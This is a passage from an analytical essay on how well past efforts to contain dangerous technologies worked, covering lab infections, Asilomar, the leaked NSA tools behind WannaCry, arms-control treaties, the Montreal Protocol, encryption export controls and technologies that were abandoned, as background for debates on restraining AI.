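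Under-reporting makes any such rate too low. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in 22 years. But *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, by El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) at the Canadian government's health agency, described nine incidents that led to infections in the last six of those years alone. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* compiled 71 events, only three of which had appeared in an earlier review of medical papers. With so little overlap, both searches probably missed many events.

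Laboratory infections can go unrecorded for fairly ordinary reasons. A worker who catches tuberculosis or influenza may have caught it at home. Scientists see little to publish in a routine infection, and employers may prefer to keep quiet. Alison Young, an investigative journalist, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that no universal system tracks laboratory accidents or infections. She described workers who treated repeated tuberculosis infections almost as a battle scar. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite simulations in which an escaped pandemic influenza virus had a 5 to 15% chance of going undetected.

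Mild infections are the least likely to be reported, so published cases make infections look rarer and deadlier than they are. Trends are just as hard to measure. In 1951 two American researchers surveyed about 5,000 US laboratories and found 1,342 infections, more than four times as many as Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide for 2000 to 2021. Laboratories have surely become safer since workers stopped sucking samples into glass tubes by mouth. But the earlier researchers asked laboratories directly, while the later ones searched for published reports, so nobody can say how much of the fall is real.

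The counts are more useful for comparing kinds of accident. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports that in the newest count the odds of a death were 148 times as high when staff had failed to inactivate a germ as when someone had pricked themselves with a needle. Someone who pricks a finger knows at once and can get treatment, but staff who don't know that inactivation has failed take no precautions, as in Beijing. In 2015 a US Army laboratory in Utah was found to have been shipping live anthrax that it believed was dead. The exact ratio isn't very reliable, because fatal incidents are much more likely to be recorded, and this bias may be stronger for some kinds of accident than for others.

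### Gene splicing and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and they feared a kind of escape that never happened. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out and infected people. Berg dropped the plan, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks.

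About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, riskier ones needed more secure laboratories, and a few were too dangerous to do. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976.

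The feared epidemics and cancers did not appear. From 1979 the institutes relaxed the rules in stages, and by the early 1980s scientists could do most gene splicing with ordinary precautions. Berg later considered the meeting a success, and people often cite it as a model of scientists controlling their own invention. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to think it was a mistake because the danger was imaginary.

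The years after the rules were relaxed are better evidence on this disagreement than the years of strict rules, when both explanations predict that nothing would go wrong. Suppose that gene splicing under ordinary precautions caused an outbreak once in 100,000 experiments. The chance of seeing no outbreak in a million such experiments would be about 1 in 22,000. Laboratories have done many millions without one, so the danger from the kinds of work that the rules came to allow must have been very small.

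Direct tests also suggested that the risk was low. Volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it soon died out in their guts. In the late 1970s researchers at the National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had bred one of the weakened strains, at first advocated strict precautions but changed his mind in 1977 after reviewing the evidence.

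But Watson's conclusion does not follow, because in 1975 nobody had done these tests, and the rules gave scientists time to do them before millions of experiments depended on the answer. Scientists still need secure laboratories to alter dangerous germs, so the good record partly reflects their success in separating safe work from unsafe work. Most participants at Asilomar had said that they did not know how large the danger was, so it is hard to score them as forecasters. Their choice delayed some research and, as it turned out, prevented little harm, but they would have needed the same caution if the tests had later found serious danger.

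Fifty years later, in February 2025, scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar to reassess the first conference, focusing mostly on what it had left out. The 1975 organisers had set aside biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to apply the new genetics to them. They had invited few people from outside science. They had also assumed that engineered organisms would stay indoors, but companies now make microbes and plants meant to live in fields. The 2025 meeting therefore had sessions on weapons and on organisms beyond containment. It also discussed "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Many biologists want nobody to make them, even in a more secure laboratory, because immune systems might not recognise them.

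The Asilomar rules worked under favorable conditions. The people who might cause harm wrote the rules themselves, few of them had any reason to cheat, and small experiments could reveal the risk before a large accident happened.

### "Nobody but us"

Software is harder to contain than a germ because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Each copy also works as well as the original.

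The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, looks for flaws in widely used software. It can report a flaw to the manufacturer, which makes everyone's computers safer, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. Anyone else who finds a secret flaw can use it too. American officials used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws they thought they could safely keep secret. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2013 that some flaws could be exploited only by someone with enormous computing power, and that the agency had no duty to get them fixed.

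The doctrine had some support. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied about 200 secret flaws and the tools built on them. They estimated that outsiders would independently find about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. At that rate, an agency that expected nobody else to find a given flaw within a year would be right about 94% of the time. But if it kept 20 flaws, the chance that outsiders would find at least one within the year would be about 69%. Other researchers that year estimated much higher rates of rediscovery.

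In 2017 a secret NSA hacking tool became public through a theft or a leak. The tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows operating system that the agency had kept secret. Former officials later told reporters that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and that some staff had worried about what would happen if it got loose. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to offer NSA tools online. Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency, and the group published the tool in April.

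On 12 May 2017 somebody used the leaked tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A security researcher found a way to stop most of the spread within hours. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which had not needed to find the flaw or build the tool itself.

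"Nobody but us" was a judgment about rivals' skill, and it did not cover the NSA's ability to keep its own files secure. Forecasts of the Soviet bomb had similarly ignored spies. The NSA was not unusually careless. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools, and a court later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them. The two agencies had more experience of keeping secrets than almost any other organisation, yet tools from both were published within a two-month period.

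Secret software has also escaped without doing much harm. In 2010 security companies discovered Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant. It had spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant. Its makers failed to contain it, but they had designed it to do damage only where it found the equipment it targeted, and it left almost all the other computers unharmed.

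Officials in Birmingham and Beijing could trace and quarantine the people exposed. After the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool, nobody could trace and contain every copy, so safety depended on millions of computer owners installing Microsoft's fix. Many had not installed it when WannaCry struck two months after its release. Six weeks after WannaCry, another attack used the same tool, along with other methods, and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion.

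## International bans and controls that failed or worked

Governments try to control technologies by promising one another not to use a weapon or make a chemical, or by forbidding their own companies to sell something abroad. Such rules depend on people they do not control, such as rival governments, foreign firms and hobbyists. Five attempts between 1899 and the 1990s had very different results.

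### The 1899 declaration against poison gas

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, governments banned a weapon that no army had yet put into service. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) committed them to abstain from using projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration applied only to wars between its parties, and it stopped binding them once a country that was not a party joined the fighting. It required no inspections and set no penalty for violations. It banned only the use of gas shells in war, so governments could still develop and store them.

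The terms suggest that the delegates had limited trust in one another. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval historian, refused to sign. He argued that since nobody had perfected a gas shell, nobody could say whether it would be crueller than existing weapons. He also thought it illogical to worry about choking soldiers with gas when navies could legally sink a ship at midnight and drown its crew.

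Both sides tried tear gas early in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French lines. Germany's defenders argued that this did not breach the 1899 Hague Declaration, which banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, because a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides were soon firing huge numbers of gas shells. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people and injured about a million. The declaration stopped binding anyone in 1917, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

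When this ban on gas was broken, the victims knew at once, so better detection would not have saved it. The only penalty available to them was to use gas themselves, and they did. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned the use of gas in war and again provided no inspectors. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind. The great powers had large stocks but did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War. Most historians credit fear of retaliation more than respect for the law. A treaty that banned possession of chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check did not take effect until 1997.

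### The Baruch Plan

The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy was far more ambitious. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, produced the first version with help from Oppenheimer and other experts. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the committee did not believe inspections would be enough. It wanted a new United Nations agency to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a large lead if the agreement collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on fuel the agency supplied.

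President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted the great powers to give up their Security Council veto on atomic matters. The plan would begin with a survey of uranium and other resources, including those in the Soviet Union, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

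Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking force. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The lack of Soviet support ended the plan's chances, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

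Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was that any sequence of steps favoured one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, remarked that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead. Inspection was a still harder problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme.

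Neither the American nor the Soviet government much wanted the agreement. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly on the bomb for years and to win any race that followed. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda. The forecasts of a long monopoly did harm, because anyone who did not expect a Soviet bomb until the 1960s had little reason to make concessions in 1946.

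Better forecasts would probably not have rescued the plan. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The government had this fairly good estimate and still did not reach a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe think that success would have required a very different history, such as Stalin's early death or two sides of roughly equal strength.

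The committee that drafted the first version believed it could work, but made a technical mistake. It hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes (variants of the same element), which would spoil them for bombs but leave them usable as fuel. Other scientists and General Groves criticised the idea as soon as the government published it, and it never became a dependable safeguard. Even if both governments had signed, their security would have depended partly on a method that did not work as hoped.

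The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Narrower agreements later did better, notably the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allowed the existing nuclear powers to keep their weapons. Both results fit the general rule in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) that arms control does not usually happen when it would limit the powerful.

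### The Biological Weapons Convention

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November President Nixon gave up the American programme. The British draft also banned research on such weapons and provided for on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet governments dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Without inspections, each country had to monitor the others by its own means. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

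The American negotiators knew how weak the Biological Weapons Convention was. They thought the Soviet Union would refuse inspections, and the chief negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross and Klotz 2021, *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*). Many governments accepted the risk of cheating because they saw little military use for germs, especially once the great powers had nuclear weapons, and so thought a country that cheated would gain very little.

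At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's account, the programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. In a war, the factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

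The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk led Western governments to suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. In 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors.

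South Africa's case was smaller but also counts against the assumption that nobody would want biological weapons. In 1977 a senior South African defence scientist, Jean de Villiers, concluded that biological warfare offered the country no advantage, except perhaps in limited and secret operations. The government faced growing unrest after the Soweto uprising of 1976, and in 1981 it began a programme to supply poisons and germs for assassinations, which were the kind of operation de Villiers had excepted.

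Cross and Klotz nonetheless judge that the convention has worked. By 2020 it had 183 parties, and nearly all the countries that once had weapons programmes had abandoned them. That year the US State Department concluded that only North Korea had an active offensive programme, though since 2021 it has said that Russia has one too. Trager argues that even a violated treaty can reduce the danger by stigmatising the weapons. Hardly any government now admits to having them, and few scientists could admit to making them.

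Nearly all parties to the Biological Weapons Convention kept their word, but the Soviet Union, a founding party, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Confidence in the treaty therefore looks well founded if one counts countries and badly misplaced if one counts weapons. The number of known violators is also a minimum. It took a defector to expose the Soviet programme, which had dozens of sites, so a programme with one or two might never come to light.

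Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have allowed investigations and random visits. The United States withdrew from the talks in July 2001. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American officials argued that the protocol would miss violators, create a false sense of security, burden drug companies and expose secrets about the country's defences. Other delegations thought it a reasonable compromise. The dispute resembled the one over Soviet inspections in 1946, but biological weapons are harder to inspect for, because a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make vaccine, while a reactor that makes plutonium is hard to hide.

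### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, spray cans and foams once relied on CFCs, which manufacturers liked because they were stable and did not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

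The Montreal Protocol achieved more than its makers first promised. They initially agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990, after further scientific work, they agreed to end it. Governments report their figures every year and license their trade, and the treaty bars them from trading the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Rich countries also pay into a fund that covers the extra costs poorer ones face in switching to substitutes. Their contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. An official interviewed in Mongabay's *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021) called the fund a pillar of the protocol's success.

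UNEP calculates that governments have phased out 99% of the listed ozone-depleting substances, or about 1.8 million tonnes a year weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. If countries keep following the rules, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in a decade, but scientists quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air. They said the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

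Somebody broke the ban on CFC-11, a chemical whose phase-out was supposed to be complete by 2010. Its emissions should have fallen steadily afterwards, but they rose from 2013. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) explains how scientists noticed. Measurements from two networks of stations, taken in clean air at remote sites, showed that the yearly fall in the gas's concentration had slowed from 0.8% to 0.5%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which meant that the new source lay mostly in the north. Stations downwind of eastern China then recorded plumes rich in CFC-11, from which the scientists estimated that the region accounted for about 60% of the increase, give or take 40 percentage points.

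Journalists and other investigators traced much of the gas to small factories in eastern China that probably used it to make insulating foam. Scientists published the finding in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had returned to their earlier level, apparently because the Chinese government had cracked down. According to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023), the illegal production delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about a year, though scientists had feared a delay of up to a decade. Detection still took about five years and depended partly on geography. Few regions have stations that can locate a source in this way, so if the factories had been elsewhere, scientists might have detected the gas in the global total without being able to locate them.

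The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients in other products, and this exemption may do more damage than the illegal factories did. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, trace the exemption to two expert assumptions from the 1990s, that only 0.5% of these ingredients would leak and that factories would use less of them over time. The leakage is typically 3.6%, and reported use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, these figures imply leaks roughly 19 times as large as they would be if 0.5% leaked and use had stayed at its 2000 level. Reimann and colleagues calculate that if the leaks continue at the present rate, they will delay recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by about seven years. UNEP's 99% figure covers only controlled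 uses, so it excludes these ingredients.

### American controls on encryption

In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The rules classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. A company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and exporting it without one could bring ten years in prison. For the first half of the decade, officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits (binary digits). A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an agency with powerful computers to try them all. The policy could work only if foreigners couldn't get stronger encryption elsewhere.

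US export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, gave away a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies quickly reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Because the rules did not apply to printed books, PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages. In 1995 a French student used borrowed computer time to break a 40-bit key in eight days, so the encryption that Americans could export no longer reliably protected credit card numbers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the controls were losing them sales without any benefit,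 and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

The controls probably did let spy agencies read communications more easily for several years. Some companies sold the weak version of their products everywhere to avoid the expense of making two, and most ordinary users abroad did not look for PGP. But programmers left support for the weak keys in a great deal of software after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the weak keys.

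### Why two of the five mostly held

The table compares conditions at the time each control was in force or under negotiation.

| Control | Possible producers | Substitutes | Detecting a breach | Incentive to cheat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration | A few industrial powers | Other weapons, though they had not broken the stalemate | Easy | High in a long war | Collapsed in 1915 |
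| Baruch Plan | One country, with others close behind | None | Hard without inspectors | Very high | Never adopted |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any country with a drug industry | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Very hard | Low for most, high for the Soviet military | Most countries complied, one cheated massively |
| Montreal Protocol | A limited number of chemical firms, and later small factories | Good, once firms had developed them | Fairly easy, from air samples | Moderate | 99% of controlled uses phased out |
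| Encryption controls | Hundreds of firms and many hobbyists | The same product from other suppliers | Easy to see foreign use, hard to stop copying | High | Largely abandoned in 2000 |

Controls on gas and the atomic bomb failed even though there were few producers, though the large number of encryption producers does seem to be why those controls failed. How easily violations could be detected does not separate the successes from the failures either. The ban on gas collapsed even though everyone could see when it was used, and most countries have apparently kept to the Biological Weapons Convention despite how hard it is to spot a germ factory. Detection helped with CFC-11 because the Chinese government could shut the factories down and lost little by doing so.

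Substitutes can help or hurt a control, depending on what they replace. A new refrigerant did the job of a CFC without the harm, so a company could obey the Montreal Protocol and keep selling refrigerators. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Foreign encryption replaced American products but gave buyers the same ability that the export controls were supposed to deny them.

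The incentive to cheat fits the results best. Trager notes that bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought their other weapons were more effective. But people often judge the incentive after they know the outcome. In 1972, Western officials had good reasons to think the Soviet military didn't want germ weapons. The Soviets built them anyway, so the officials were wrong about the country that mattered most. A treaty-maker would need to estimate a rival's motives in advance, and people who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons also misjudged them.

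Five cases cannot show which of four conditions matters most, and these five are famous partly because they ended dramatically.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that people can easily steer a technology only before they see why they should, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When few people owned cars, for example, nobody could foresee the traffic jams, smog and suburbs they would bring. By the time those effects were plain, cars were entrenched because people had built their homes, jobs and cities around them. If timing decided whether controls worked, early ones would fail because the people who wrote them had misunderstood the technology, and late ones because the technology had become too hard to change.

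The gas declaration came early and failed, only partly because of ignorance. The delegates banned gas before any army had used it, but they did not foresee that an army might release it from cylinders, which their wording did not cover. A broader ban would probably have failed too, since both sides went on to fire gas shells, which the wording was meant to cover. The Baruch Plan also came early, when only one country had the bomb, and its supporters correctly predicted an arms race. In both cases people saw the danger but either could not agree on how to prevent it or did not keep the agreement. Collingridge's dilemma leaves out this obstacle because it treats society as a single body that needs only to know what to do and have the means to do it.

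The Montreal Protocol worked even though it came late. By 1987, when it was signed, companies had been making CFCs for more than half a century and the world was producing more than 1.8 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*. The change was slow and cost billions of dollars, as Collingridge would have expected, but it was possible because manufacturers could usually replace the chemical and keep most of the product. Entrenchment depends less on a technology's age than on how much else has to change with it. The protocol also took effect before CFCs had done most of the harm they would have done without it.

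Encryption fits Collingridge's argument better. By the late 1990s banks and online shops needed strong encryption to do business, so the government faced opposition from well-funded businesses as well as from people who objected on principle.

Collingridge expected forecasts to be wrong, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct rather than try harder to predict. The Montreal Protocol largely followed this pattern. Its parties began with a partial cut, commissioned regular scientific reviews and tightened the limits as evidence came in. The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with uncertainty in another way, by banning any germ or toxin held without a peaceful purpose instead of listing the forbidden ones. It therefore covered genetically engineered germs before anyone had made one, although the Soviet government violated it.

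Trager wants standing international bodies that could regulate dangerous technologies before they spread, because it is easier to stop countries acquiring a capability than to make them give it up. Such bodies would help with ignorance and delay, but would do less to restrain a government that sees the technology as vital to its survival, as Stalin saw the bomb.

Even the most successful of the five controls ran into both halves of the dilemma, through its exemption for chemical ingredients. The parties could have restricted leaks cheaply in the 1990s, but their experts thought the problem was tiny and shrinking. Manufacturers now use the same ingredients to make newer refrigerants and a plastic for electric car batteries. The parties can still require factories to leak less, but the rule would now apply to an industry that uses more than two and a half times as much of these chemicals as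 it did in 2000.

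## Technologies that were delayed or given up

Governments and companies have dropped many technologies without a treaty, because the projects cost too much, lost budget fights, or frightened the public. How often this happens helps test the confident claim, made by people who worry about control, that a useful technology will always spread.

### The argument that technology always spreads

In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) describes a "single, seemingly immutable law" that every foundational technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and widespread. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in the eight years after he invented the first practical one in 1885. A little over a century later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons at best "a very partial and uneasy exception",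 because thousands of warheads remain and there have been many accidents and close calls.

Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, think governments and companies are unlikely to agree to moratoriums on technologies that could bring them so much power and money. They also consider bans dangerous because they think stagnant societies tend to collapse. They acknowledge that some rulers did refuse new technology. The Ottoman government did not license a Turkish-language printing press until 1727, and imperial China turned away British manufactures. Both eventually gave way, so Suleyman and Bhaskar count these refusals as failures of containment.

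Whether these delays failed depends on the period considered. Turkish printing began in the Ottoman Empire about 280 years after Gutenberg, so an official who promised in 1500 to keep it out for a century would have been right, with more than a century to spare.

A worse problem is that the list of technologies behind the claim leaves out any that failed to spread. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book identifies 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning ones with uses across the whole economy, all of which spread around the world. But nobody calls an invention a general-purpose technology until it has spread, so this result follows from the definition. If the 24 had been a random sample of inventions, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 12% of inventions fail to spread. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, add that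 professional historians of technology would find the book's picture of successive waves simplistic.

Forecasters have also overestimated how far a technology would spread. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20%. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 operated until 2023. High costs, stricter regulation, slower growth in demand and public opposition all contributed, even though the technology was useful and well understood and the federal government promoted it.

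### What people have dropped, and why

Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog lists technologies that states and companies held back and briefly explains why. The table sorts some of them by what seems to have been the main motive, although several had more than one.

| Motive | Technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of harm | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | The United States cancelled it in 1964, partly because its exhaust would have been radioactive |
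| Fear of harm | Weather weapons | The United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the monsoon, then stopped |
| Cost or little use | Nuclear-powered aircraft | The United States cancelled them in 1961 after about 15 years and $1 billion |
| Cost or little use | Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave them up |
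| Cost or little use | Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb | Nobody built it |
| Politics | OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network | A government committee stopped it |
| Politics | French hovertrains | They fell victim to conflicts of interest among officials |
| Mistaken belief | Mechanised sawmills in England | Investors avoided them for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them |

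Only two of the eight rows, the nuclear-powered cruise missile and the weather programmes, come under fear of harm, and neither is a clear example. The American military gave up little by cancelling the cruise missile because it already had ballistic missiles. The United States stopped seeding clouds two days after a journalist exposed the operation in 1972, and governments agreed on a treaty against such methods only in 1976. Publicity therefore seems to have stopped the programme, although Maas credits treaties. The treaty then made the programme harder to restart.

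The motive for giving up a technology affects how long the decision lasts. A government that drops a weapon because of its cost may return to it when the cost falls or a rival's defences improve. Russia announced in 2018 that it was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, more than fifty years after the United States gave up its own. Electric cars had about as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, and manufacturers now sell millions of electric cars.

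The sawmills show that uncertainty about the law can lead to restraint even when there is no ban. But a mistaken belief that something is banned gives no protection once somebody checks the law. Maas also lists the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving. It did not appear until 1733, some five thousand years after people began to weave. This delay does not count as restraint, because people cannot decide against an invention they have not thought of.

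Maas argues that people tend to assume in hindsight that most of the abandoned weapons would never have worked, and so mistake a real choice for an accurate judgment that the project was hopeless. The nuclear aircraft partly supports this argument, because American engineers had run jet engines on a reactor's heat on the ground, though they were still far from an aircraft that the air force could use.

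The strongest evidence in the survey is that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Ten countries, counting South Africa, have built a bomb, so 21 to 28 programmes, or about two-thirds to three-quarters, never produced one. The range is wide because it is hard to say when a government's interest becomes a programme.

Suleyman and Maas can both be right about nuclear weapons, because Suleyman counts technologies and Maas mostly counts decisions. Maas's count is the better guide to what a particular government will do, but Suleyman's concern is more relevant if a single owner of a technology could cause a catastrophe.

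Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected. Governments seem to have found it easier to hold back on their own when a project was slow, with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

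### Protest movements and the choice of comparison

A study of protest movements, written for a summer research project on threats to humanity's survival, disputed Suleyman's comparison of AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. It argued that AI should be compared with technologies that had similar forces driving them and similar reasons for restraint. Individual inventors such as Benz and Gutenberg developed many of the earlier general-purpose technologies, whereas a few very large companies build the most advanced AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. The author therefore looked at six other cases: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops.

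For each case, the author estimated how much protests had raised the chance of the outcome. One case was a Harvard project to test ways of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Researchers planned a trial flight in northern Sweden that would release no particles. Harvard's advisers put the flight on hold in 2021 after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region. The university later ended the project. Protest was estimated to have made the cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. The estimate was 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and only 1 to 15 points for Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons.

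These figures are rough guesses. The author spent two to five hours on each case, except for the crops, which had a longer, separate study, and asked readers to point out mistakes. The author also disclosed taking part in protests against AI. Even with years of research, no one could observe what Harvard would have done without the letter of protest.

The choice of cases also favours protest, because the author looked for technologies that protesters had helped to restrain and left out failed protests, such as the machine-breaking by English textile workers in the 1810s. Fossil fuels hardly belong on the list, since by the study's own figures they still supplied 84% of the world's energy. The author includes them because he or she credits protesters with bringing forward British targets for cutting emissions.

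The argument about comparisons is better than the estimates. A government can stop a technology more easily when a few large companies build it, because they are easier to find than thousands of tinkerers. But general-purpose technologies are hard to give up mainly because so many people find uses for them, whoever invented them. Farmers in the Americas planted genetically modified crops on a vast scale even though Europe rejected them. A narrower comparison based on who builds a technology can therefore make it look easier to stop, because it leaves out the pressure from users.

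### Did Japan give up the gun?

The most famous example of restraint is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Maas's survey lists it as a 250-year ban on firearms. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, popularized the story in his short book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979).

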